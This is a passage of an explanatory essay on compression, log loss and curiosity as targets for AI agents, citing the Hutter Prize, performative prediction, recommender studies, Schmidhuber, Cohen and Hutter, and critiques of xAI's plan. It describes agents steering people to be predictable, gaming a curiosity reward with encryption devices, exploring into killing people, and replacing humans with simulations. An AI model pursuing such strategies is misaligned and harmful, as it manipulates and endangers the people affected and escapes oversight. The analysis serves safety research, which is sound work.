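Suppose three days out of four are sunny, at random. A forecaster who always gives sun a 75% chance has an average log loss of 0.81 bits a day. Always saying 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and always saying 99% gives an average of 1.67 bits because the loss on each rainy day is so large. A 75% forecast gives the lowest average loss, so a forecaster who can't affect the weather does best by stating the true odds.

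*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains how arithmetic coding turns these penalties into file sizes. To send the message "sun, sun, rain", the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower 75% to sun and the rest to rain. The first sunny day narrows the interval to 0–0.75, the second to 0–0.5625, and the rainy day to 0.4219–0.5625. The width of the final interval, 0.1406, is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole message. The sender transmits enough binary digits to identify a range inside this interval. Here the digits are 1000, which covers 0.5 to 0.5625. A receiver with the same forecaster divides the interval in the same way to recover the message.

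A less probable message has a narrower interval, which takes more digits to identify. A message of probability p has a log loss of −log₂ p bits, and its code length is that number rounded up, plus one. The three-day message has a log loss of 2.83 bits, so its code has 4 bits. The code is less than 2 bits longer than the log loss however long the message is, so the compressed size of a long file is practically equal to its log loss.

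A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding the letter A to a text would lengthen the compressed file by 2 bits, and adding B would lengthen it by 3, the compressor in effect assigns A twice the probability of B. Delétang and colleagues used this to make gzip, an ordinary file compressor, fill in the missing halves of photographs. The results were much noisier than those of a large language model, though neither produced coherent pictures.

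Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text by minimising log loss. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Although its training data was mainly text, it also beat the specialised formats PNG on images and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract and results table give different figures for Chinchilla (43.4% and 48.0% for images, 16.4% and 21.0% for speech), but it beats both formats on either set. A far smaller model trained only on Wikipedia compressed other Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of image files.

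### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter has offered money for better compression since 2006. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the current task is to compress enwik9, the first gigabyte of a copy of the English Wikipedia, without losing any data. An entrant who beats the record by some percentage receives that percentage of €500,000. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the listed record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024. They improved on the previous record by 1.59% and earned €7,950.

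The contest is based on the idea that compression requires finding regularities, and that finding them takes intelligence. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, gives the example of a thousand digits that look random. Anyone who recognises them as the digits of π can replace them with a short program and predict the next digit. A second example is an encyclopedia article on markup languages with twelve words deleted. Pattern matching is enough to restore a few of them, others require English grammar or the concept of counting, and the last ones require knowing the subject. If a program could restore as much as a person can, then on this view it should count as understanding the text equally well.

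Entrants must count the size of the decompressor, the program that restores the file. Otherwise someone could submit a one-gigabyte decompressor that contains all of enwik9 and prints it from an empty archive. With the program included, the total is

size of the model + (−log₂ of the probability the model gives to the data).

A model that has memorised the file makes the second term zero, but the model is then at least as large as the file's best compression. A model that assigns every file the same probability is tiny but achieves no compression. The best entry is between these extremes, where each regularity in the model saves more bits than are needed to describe it.

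Nobody can prove that an entry is the best possible, because the smallest possible size is the Kolmogorov complexity of enwik9, which is incomputable for the same reason as the complexities in Υ. The Hutter Prize organisers add that if the universe follows simple computable laws from a simple starting point, a program of a few kilobytes could in principle simulate it, find the Wikipedia file inside and print it. An agent that pursued the smallest possible file would therefore never know that it had finished, and would always have some reason to acquire more computing power to keep searching. This is an inference, and it assumes an agent without the contest's limits on time and memory.

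If the model's size counts towards the score, Chinchilla's total for one gigabyte of Wikipedia is about 140 times the size of the original, because its parameters take up 140 gigabytes. At the rates above, it would have to compress around 580 gigabytes of similar text before it overtook gzip. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* praises the elegance of counting model size but argues that this rule has made the contest irrelevant, because modern AI improves through very large models. It proposes replacing the rule with a test on text that does not exist yet, such as the next month's changes to Wikipedia, which no model could have memorised.

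One objection to the reasoning behind the contest is that a .zip program compresses text, apparently without understanding any of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even this program is sensitive to some structure, but concludes that compression alone doesn't determine what a system has understood. A stenographer's shorthand is shorter than the speech it records, yet it doesn't help anyone predict the next speech. This seems right, so a compression score depends heavily on which data the examiners choose and how much of it they hold back.

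### Whether better compressors are more capable

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether language models that compress text better are also more capable. They measured how many bits per character each of 31 publicly available models from different organisations needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They compared this with the models' average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, which they used as a working definition of intelligence.

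The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a straight line, with higher scores for fewer bits. A model's average score typically differed from the line's prediction by about 3 percentage points. This was impressive for models that differed in size, design and training data, but the result depended on several conditions.

- The text has to match the skill. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or general knowledge with the compression of code.
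- Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics results because these models appeared to have seen test material during training. Their scores were higher than their compression would predict.
- The study covered only base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not the later stage that turns them into assistants. The later stage makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text, so a pure compression target would tend to favour the base model over the assistant that people find more useful. This last step is an inference.

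Later work supports a relationship between compression and test scores, but not a linear one. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried the earlier method on newer coding models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation. They then added more programming languages and tasks, and gave each model a little extra training so that badly formatted answers would not lower its score. With these changes, compression correlated strongly (−0.956) with the logarithm of the test score, so saving a given number of bits multiplied the score by a roughly constant factor instead of adding a constant number of points. The fit was worse for individual tasks and for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues caution that nobody can yet accurately calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

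The newest comparison, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), tested 80 base models on 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, science and code. The samples date from July 2026, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. Models that compressed technical text better tended to score higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Larger models generally compressed better, with diminishing returns.

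Their results also show that how models rank depends on the choice of text. RWKV7-G1J, a model with 13 billion parameters, compressed English fiction to 9.30% of its original size and mathematics papers to 6.13%. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model compressed them to 9.73% and 5.78%, so it predicts the mathematics papers better but the fiction worse. Tan and colleagues calculate an overall score by giving each of their 14 categories equal weight, a reasonable choice but one they could not have based on measurement. The weights play the same role here as the reference machine does in Υ.

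All three studies look at models trained in mostly similar ways, and none of these models could alter the text it was scored on. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the approach from models alone to agentic systems, which add components that let a model act. But once a system can act, good prediction no longer has to come from understanding.

### When the predictor can change the data

The average log loss of any predictor has two parts:

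average log loss = unpredictability of the events + error in the predictions.

The first part is the entropy of the events, the loss in bits per event that even a perfect forecaster would have. The second is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. In the weather example, the forecaster who said 50% had a loss of 0.81 bits because the weather is random and another 0.19 because the forecast was wrong.

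A passive predictor, which is scored on fixed data, can reduce only the second part, by learning. If designers select the best compressor of enwik9, it affects people only through the electricity and data used to train it. An agent whose actions influence what happens next can also reduce the first part, by making events more predictable.

The proposal to test systems on future Wikipedia edits shows how easily a contest can move from the first case to the second. A system with an editing account could add thousands of formulaic articles on asteroids and then predict them almost perfectly. The organisers would partly prevent this by freezing each entry and running it on their own machines, and they might filter out vandalism, but the system's owners could still make the edits themselves. Nobody could do this to enwik9 because it has not changed since 2006.

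An agent with full control of its inputs could use the delusion box to show itself endless zeros. Most predictors lack that control, and the more realistic concern is that they would influence the people whose behaviour they predict.

### The price of an open choice

Suppose that a man cooks on 60% of evenings and eats out on the other 40%, with no pattern that anyone could detect. A household assistant has to predict each evening's choice, and its only aim is to keep its log loss low. If it knows the odds exactly, it pays on average

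−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits per choice.

The assistant also orders the groceries and answers questions about restaurants. It gets him to cook on 95% of evenings by always filling the fridge and mentioning long waits for tables. The average code length is then 0.29 bits, so the assistant gains 0.68 bits for each choice it has narrowed, or about 250 bits a year.

| Chance of the likelier option | Average cost per choice (bits) |
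|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The assistant would gain just as much by getting him to eat out on 95% of evenings. Log loss depends only on how predictable he is, not on which option he prefers, whether he knows about the steering, or whether he ends up better off.

The assistant could also improve its score by learning about him, if there were information that helped predict his choices. Suppose he cooks 90% of the time after half of his working days and 30% of the time after the other half, and his diary shows which days are which. An assistant that read the diary would save 0.30 bits per choice without changing what he did, so it has a reason to watch him closely. But steering him saves more than twice as much, and once the assistant has learned everything that helps predict his choices, it can improve its score further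 only by steering him.

The agent's incentives also depend on how the designers add up the losses. An agent that minimises its total log loss benefits from making uncertain events rarer. Somebody who makes ten 60/40 choices a day adds 9.7 bits a day to the total, which the agent can eliminate by confining or killing them. If the designers use the average loss per event instead, the agent can leave the person alone and lower the average by adding a million readings from a sensor that never changes. Rewarding the number of bits saved by compression gives the agent a reason to produce as much repetitive data as possible, which takes storage and energy that others might need.

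These conclusions follow from the definition of log loss. They assume that steering doesn't itself worsen the agent's score, and that the agent takes the later effects of its actions into account. A predictor that considers only the current event, and can't influence it, has no incentive to make later events easier to predict.

### The dark-room problem

The same issue arose in neuroscience. Karl Friston has proposed that living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise is the log loss of their sensations under their own model of the world. Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them.

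Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on the kind of creature. People expect to eat, move about and meet others, so an empty dark room would be very surprising to them. If a person's model gives an hour of daytime darkness a probability of 1%, each such hour carries 6.6 bits of surprise, while an hour of ordinary light carries about 0.01. On this account, known as active inference, an animal's expectations take the place of the goals in other theories.

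The reply explains why evolved animals leave dark rooms, but it depends on expectations that experience does not erase. Suppose the person learns by counting, and starts as if they had seen 1 dark hour and 99 light ones. After 100 hours in the dark, the next dark hour carries 1 bit of surprise, and after 1,000 it carries 0.14. A predictor that learns freely gets used to the room unless evolution or a designer fixes some expectations in advance, such as expecting to be fed. For an artificial agent, fixing those expectations amounts to choosing its goals. The prediction score was attractive because nobody had to say what the agent should want, and it then loses that advantage. This last step is an inference and does not appear in the published reply.

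Later versions of active inference add a second answer, in which agents also prefer actions they expect to be informative. Such an agent leaves the dark room because it has nothing more to learn there. But seeking information is a different target from predicting accurately. So is compression progress, which rewards improvement in the agent's model.

### Evidence on predictions that change people

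*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that influence what they forecast. It distinguishes a stable predictor, which is best for the data its own use produces, from an optimal predictor, which has the lowest loss once its influence on the data is counted.

The two can differ even with a single person. Suppose an app announces a probability q that its user will choose the first of two options, and the announcement changes the actual probability to 0.3 + 0.5q. If the app starts by announcing 50%, it will observe 55%, announce that, observe 57.5%, and settle at 60%, where announcement and behaviour agree. This stable forecast has an average loss of 0.97 bits per choice. The loss is lowest, at 0.92 bits, when the app announces 82%. That forecast is wrong, but it pushes the user towards the first option, which the user then chooses 71% of the time.

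Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable predictor if people respond weakly enough to its predictions and the loss is well behaved enough. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal predictors are close together. Their experiments used real credit data but simulated applicants' responses. In the app example, ordinary retraining ends at 60% and only a system that searches for the lowest loss overall ends at 82%, so the training method can matter as much as the score.

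Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. In one test, a learner could either take a larger reward now or give some of it up to make later rewards higher. The researchers wanted learners that always took the larger immediate reward. Some learners did so until the researchers added an outer training process that compared whole learners over time and copied the successful ones. This process could favour learners that gave up immediate reward for later gains. In a toy simulation of content recommendation, strong versions of the process improved performance by shifting the population of users. In the simple tests, the researchers removed the effect by regularly moving learners between environments, so that each one inherited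 the consequences of another's actions.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a more detailed simulation than that one, whose users were a few lines of code, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They argue that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to change what users like, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. They trained a model on records of simulated users' behaviour to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then penalised recommenders for moving preferences too far from changes considered safe, such as those that would happen without interference. The penalised recommenders avoided manipulating the simulated users and still engaged them. A system scored on log loss has a similar incentive, because its score improves when people become easier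 to predict.

Experiments have tested parts of this process on people. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes a study in which volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The arrangement affected which results people chose across tens of thousands of clicks, so a search engine can steer behaviour without changing anyone's mind.

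Changing opinions appears to be harder. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, who used a video site that resembled YouTube. The researchers altered YouTube's real recommendations to make them more balanced or more one-sided. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only small effects on political attitudes. The experiments were short, so they can't rule out effects that build up over years.

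In both studies of real people, the researchers steered the participants, and neither study tested whether a deployed system had learned to make its users more predictable because that improved its score. The evidence for this incentive comes from theory and simulation. The studies of people suggest that a system could act on it more easily by arranging people's options than by changing their views. The assistant in the cooking example only needs to arrange the man's options, because it can fill the fridge without persuading him that he likes to cook.

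## Curiosity, learning progress and the claim that humans are interesting

An agent scored on log loss can do well by making its surroundings predictable. One alternative is to score how much its model improves, which gives it a reason to look for things it doesn't yet understand. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) offers this as an account of human curiosity and as a drive for machines.

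### How compression progress works

The agent keeps a record of everything it observes, which Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, calls "holy", and it uses a model to compress that record. Because good predictions make short codes, a better model shortens the record. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, count the model's own size as well. Measured in bits, this gives

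compression progress = (old model + record encoded with it) − (new model + same record encoded with it).

Suppose a lamp has been on or off at each of 1,000 moments. A learner that sees no pattern needs 1,000 bits to store this. It then notices that the sequence repeats every ten moments, so it can store ten bits for the pattern and, say, 30 for the instruction to repeat it. Its learning progress is the 960 bits it saves. If it keeps watching the lamp, it makes no further progress.

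| What the agent watches for 1,000 moments | Log loss before learning (bits) | Possible progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar dark room | about 0 | 0 |
| Television static | 1,000 | 0 |
| The lamp, pattern not yet noticed | 1,000 | 960 |
| The lamp, pattern known | about 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises log loss prefers the dark room, or the lamp once it has learned the pattern, whereas an agent rewarded for compression progress watches the lamp only until it has learned the pattern and then looks for something else.

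Simpler curiosity rewards fail on television static. One increases with the agent's prediction error, on the theory that surprising things are worth investigating. But no agent can learn to predict static, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this the noisy-TV problem. The reward treats randomness the same as uncertainty that the agent could remove by learning.

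Rewarding the agent for seeing things it has rarely seen before has a similar fault. A black-and-white screen of 100 dots can show about 10^30 different pictures, so an agent that counted exact pictures would almost never see the same static twice. Designers can group similar pictures together, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the reward then depends on how they group them.

Schmidhuber thinks compression progress motivates mathematicians, composers, comedians and infants who explore. He presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the talk live, he argued that science and art both distil the essence of things. A scientific law shortens the description of many observations, and a good caricaturist can represent a famous face in a few lines.

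The New Atlantis objected that people who enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting enjoy the painting itself, even if a simple equation for fractals lies behind it. That is a fair criticism of compression progress as a complete theory of beauty. For an agent that maximises compression progress, though, the more important question is whether science and art are the best ways to achieve it.

### Encrypted data and revealed keys

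Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised this issue in the discussion after the talk. He describes the exchange in *AI Alignment*, a later lecture published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He granted that science compresses what we observe, but said the agent could achieve far more compression by building a device that encrypts a simple stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and later reveals the key.

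Suppose the device generates a billion ones, encrypts them with a random 128-bit key, and shows the agent only the result. Without the key, good encryption looks like noise. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take around 10^19 years. The agent therefore has to store the billion bits as they are.

Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the billion bits with the 128-bit key and a program that encrypts a billion ones with it. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the progress is

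1,000,000,000 − 10,000 − 128 = 999,989,872 bits.

On the next round the agent already has the program, so it needs little beyond the new key and gains slightly more than before. It can repeat this as often as it likes without learning anything useful. The latest Hutter Prize record improved on the previous one by about 14 million bits, and one round with the device gains about 70 times as much.

The formula allows this because it doesn't penalise the agent when hard-to-compress data, such as the billion bits, enters the record, yet it gives the full reward when that data shrinks. It does penalise forgetting. If the agent forgets a rule, its encoding gets longer and its progress is negative, so it can't increase its total reward by forgetting things and relearning them.

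Designers could try to close the loophole by subtracting the length that new data adds to the agent's compressed record. The gains and losses would then mostly cancel, and the total over the agent's life would depend only on the record's length at the start and at the end. The agent could best keep the final record short by observing almost nothing, so it would go back to the dark room. Ignoring the added length got the agent out of the room, but it also created the loophole. This is an inference from the formula, and it makes Yudkowsky's example look less like an oddity that designers could easily patch.

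His objection does not refute Schmidhuber's account of human curiosity. People don't have perfect memories or maximise a lifetime total of bits, and an agent that can't build such devices may well get its progress from science. MIRI's lecture uses the example to make the broader point that it is hard to foresee what maximises a target. An agent that searches more possibilities than its designers did may find a maximum they never considered.

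### Whether a charge for computing would stop it

The encrypted stream has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 10,128 bits, whether or not anyone has the key. An agent with unlimited computing power could try every key and find the short description at once, so it would gain nothing when the device revealed the key. The trick works only on agents with limited computing power, but Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about such agents.

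Perhaps the score should take computing time into account, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss several ways of doing this. Time-bounded complexity counts only programs that finish within a given number of steps. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. If encrypting a billion ones with a known key takes 100 billion steps, the running time adds about 37 bits, which hardly affects a gain of a billion bits.

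Neither measure prevents the trick, because the short program runs quickly. Only the search for the key is slow, and the device makes that search unnecessary. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object most interesting when it allows a shorter description of what the agent already has. By that standard, the 128-bit key would be one of the most interesting things an agent could encounter.

A larger penalty on computation could work. Suppose running the program takes 100 steps per bit of data, while copying the data out of storage takes one. A penalty of more than about a hundredth of a bit per step would then cancel the saving. But under the same penalty, the agent would gain nothing by using any scientific theory that needed more than about 100 steps for each bit it saved, which would probably include detailed simulations of the weather. The agent could also switch to a scrambling method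 that takes fewer steps, since it only needs one that it can't undo by itself.

Another option is to count only data that the agent did not cause. This would rule out its encryption devices, but also its experiments and works of art, and Schmidhuber defines curiosity as a desire to create regular data as well as to discover it. The agent could still encourage other people to build the devices. These inferences from the definitions suggest that no simple penalty for time blocks the trick without also blocking much of the science that made the target attractive.

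### Agents that seek knowledge

A knowledge-seeking agent scores itself by how much it learns about which environment it is in. An early example is Ring and Orseau's knowledge agent, which gains little from a delusion box. Its utility is −ρ(h), where h is its history so far and ρ(h) is the total weight of the hypotheses that fit that history. Its utility therefore rises as its observations rule out hypotheses.

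For example, suppose there are four hypotheses, each with a weight of ¼. If all four predict the same outcome, the experiment leaves ρ at 1. If two predict one outcome and two predict another, it leaves ρ at ½. If the split is one against three, ρ will be ¼ with probability ¼ and ¾ with probability ¾, which averages 0.625. The agent prefers the even split, which has the lowest average ρ.

This version assumes that each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome. In a world with real randomness, the agent has to treat every possible sequence of coin tosses as a separate hypothesis. Each toss then halves the total weight of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent is drawn to noise again.

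The stochastic version, which Orseau developed with Lattimore and Hutter, allows hypotheses that give only probabilities. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe its score, which is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before:

information gain = Σ w_after(ν) × log [w_after(ν) / w_before(ν)].

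Here w(ν) is the agent's belief in environment ν, and the sum covers all the environments it considers. Suppose it thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. It will learn 0.15 bits on average from one toss, because the result is evidence about which kind of coin it is. Once the agent is certain that the coin is fair, it will learn nothing from another toss, although it still can't predict the outcome.

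An ideal agent of this kind also has little to learn from the encryption device. If the device chooses its keys at random, "a device that encrypts ones with random keys" is a single hypothesis, and the key is part of the noise. Once the agent is sure of that hypothesis, it learns nothing from another billion bits or another key. Its expected total information gain can't exceed the uncertainty (entropy) in its initial beliefs, whereas compression progress from the device has no such limit.

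The immunity depends on the agent keeping track of all computable environments, which no real machine can do. A practical system would measure changes in a limited model. If that model can't break the encryption, the system might again count the revealed key as a huge discovery. Both points are inferences from the definitions.

### What thorough exploration leads to

Curiosity can also be a means to reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 agent, Inq, usually chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it sometimes explores like a knowledge-seeking agent, more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in any computable environment its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position, though that position may be inside a trap.

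Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, then prove that such agents have a serious problem. Their No Heaven Assumption is that no course of action in the true environment brings almost maximal reward for ever. If it holds, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

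To prove this, suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and never tries it again, even though the opportunity keeps coming up. Its experience is then consistent with an environment in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. That environment is computable, so the agent must do well in it too, which requires making the attempt. The argument applies for every n, so the agent must try everything infinitely often.

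The second step is arithmetic. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it still hasn't happened is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. With infinitely many attempts, it falls to zero.

Cohen and colleagues focus mainly on the agent's own destruction. The agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They count losing that ability as incapacitation, because a person who can reach a pen or a window has it. One of them remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he would never know.

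AIXI can avoid this because it may stop exploring. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the outset is worthwhile. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1%, and with rewards discounted by 10% a step, testing it again is worth at most 0.46, compared with a certain 0.5 from the first action. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would still have to keep testing it.

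The theorem covers any event that someone could in principle identify from the agent's history, formally including "the agent kills everyone in the town". But the agent won't necessarily kill them. The townspeople might lock the agent up or move out of its reach, or it might destroy itself first, and any of these could make the event inaccessible. The theorem also sets no deadline, so the event could be too far off for anyone to have reason to care about it. A pure knowledge seeker doesn't have to do well at collecting reward in every environment, so it can leave an action untried if it expects to learn little from it.

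Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent's destruction is best understood as an accident of exploration. Harming other people through exploration would be the same kind of accident. The agent could kill someone without expecting to benefit, because it can't rule out that doing so would lead to something wonderful.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, the more Mentee expects to learn by letting the mentor choose its actions for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. The researchers prove that Mentee hands over control less and less often, and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

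They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares containing walls, reward dispensers, and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor, Inq, and two other asymptotically optimal agents. Inq and those two agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

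This is encouraging, although the test was small and the mentor had perfect knowledge of the danger. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it could still generalise badly and do something disastrous. The mentor protects other people only by never trying actions that would hurt them, so if the mentor is careless about people, Mentee's exploration will be too. Mentee also learns in order to earn reward, so the method makes curiosity safer by no longer treating it as the agent's final goal.

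### The claim that people are too interesting to destroy

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safety measure. When he launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said its AI should be maximally curious and truth-seeking. He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander's essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes these remarks at length. Musk preferred curiosity to an explicit moral code because somebody would have to decide whose morality to include. He also feared that an AI trained to be good might become the opposite.

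The argument has some force. People behave in more complicated ways than rocks, and they keep producing new languages, theories and songs. An agent that destroyed people would lose information it might later want. A knowledge seeker also has less reason than a log-loss minimiser to make people predictable, at least until it has learned what it can from their unpredictable behaviour.

But the theories that define interest treat it as temporary. Schmidhuber writes that data becomes "temporarily interesting" when an observer learns to compress it better. Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied when past discoveries are a sign of further ones. Under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, they proved that the chance of another discovery roughly halves with each extra bit of model complexity searched without one. They found the same pattern in experiments on three simple kinds of computer.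 The number and size of earlier discoveries made little difference, so on this account a long history of scientific discoveries about people would do little to keep them interesting once progress stalled.

That result is about a fixed set of data, whereas people keep generating more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also accept that an agent with experience of a subject could reasonably expect steady progress from it. An AI might therefore expect people to remain interesting for a very long time. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that something a person learns from may teach an artificial system nothing, because the two learn differently and start with different knowledge.

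Scott Alexander likes Musk's aim but thinks the plan would be disastrous. He observes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. An AI that had learned enough about flourishing people might likewise move on.

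He also doubts that the AI would need intact people, because it could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles, and simulate the rest. And it might not be interested in what we value about ourselves. If fingerprints turned out to be the least predictable thing about people, for example, it might be most interested in fingerprints.

Another objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the intended kind of curiosity. Scott Alexander imagines a system that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune during training because its goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. With enough power, it might empty the solar system instead, since it would then know everything about it. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied better by something boring than by anything we would find interesting. Yudkowsky's encryption device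 is an example.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise the same two objections in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example of failed control is xAI's chatbot Grok. In 2025 its instructions told it not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect, and it then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He complained that adjusting its instructions was not enough, because the problem lay in the underlying model, and proposed training new versions on cleaned-up data. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will work, because training a system to seek truth doesn't reliably make it care about truth.

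The Grok episode is good evidence that developers can't always predict how a system will respond to an instruction, but weak evidence about how a maximally curious AI would behave, because Grok was not one. For their claim about such an AI, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their other objection, that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for discovering truths.

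The right test for a maximiser is how much it learns from the energy and matter it uses. Musk compares a world with people to one without them, but the AI would compare people with everything else it could do with the same resources. Suppose a town uses 100 units of energy a day and the AI learns 1,000 bits from it. A laboratory running simulations of the inhabitants uses 20 units, and the AI learns 600 bits. If energy is scarce, the AI can learn 3,000 bits from five different laboratories using the same energy as the town. The AI therefore replaces the town, even though the town is very interesting. The figures are invented, and real people might use less energy than their simulations, but the AI would then keep them because they were more efficient.

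### What happens to an interesting being

The four effects on others show that being "interesting" guarantees people little. A curious agent has good reasons to take resources for its research. Schmidhuber's agent never discards an observation, so its archive keeps growing. If it discovered the encryption trick, it would have a use for any amount of storage, and people would have to compete for materials with devices whose output doesn't interest them.

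Curiosity's effect on people's choices is less clear. The household assistant whose goal was a low log loss kept the fridge full so that a man would predictably cook almost every evening. A curious assistant would gain nothing from an evening it could already predict, so it has no reason to narrow his choices in that way. It might leave the fridge empty at random, or invent a family quarrel, to see what he does. If its goal were to learn how he behaves naturally, it would have a reason to leave him alone, as ecologists do with animals in the wild. But confining him would give it more control over his conditions, which would make it easier to separate the causes of his behaviour.

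The greatest danger is probably that an agent would use beings as material. It can learn a lot from taking something apart, and it may need only a few living specimens or a detailed scan to preserve its options. A copy preserves the information the agent wants about a person but does nothing for the person who was copied. If the copies are conscious, they could also suffer in experiments, in far larger numbers than the original population.

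People also become obstacles if they try to stop the experiments or switch the agent off before it has finished learning. Being interesting gives them some protection as a group, because killing everyone would destroy a source of data, but it doesn't protect a person whom the agent already understands or who resembles many others.

Human researchers can be just as curious about people, but ethics committees make them ask for consent and let participants leave. Those rules don't come from the researchers' curiosity, and they sometimes prevent researchers from learning something. A maximiser of knowledge has no such rules unless its designers add them. It would treat a refusal as another observation, and would respect it only when forcing people to take part would spoil the data. These conclusions are inferences from applying the checklist to curiosity targets in general, though Scott Alexander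 anticipated several of them in his examples.

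## Benchmarks and combined test scores

Developers train language models to minimise log loss, but they judge the trained models mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. No single benchmark covers everything people mean by intelligence, so a target based on test results would probably combine scores from many benchmarks into one number.

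### Putting different tests on one scale

A plain average would be misleading, because tests differ in difficulty and few systems take all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula similar to those that let examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, so a system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

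On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%. If the difficulty were 1, they would score 86% and 99%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 65 points on the first benchmark and 13 on the second.

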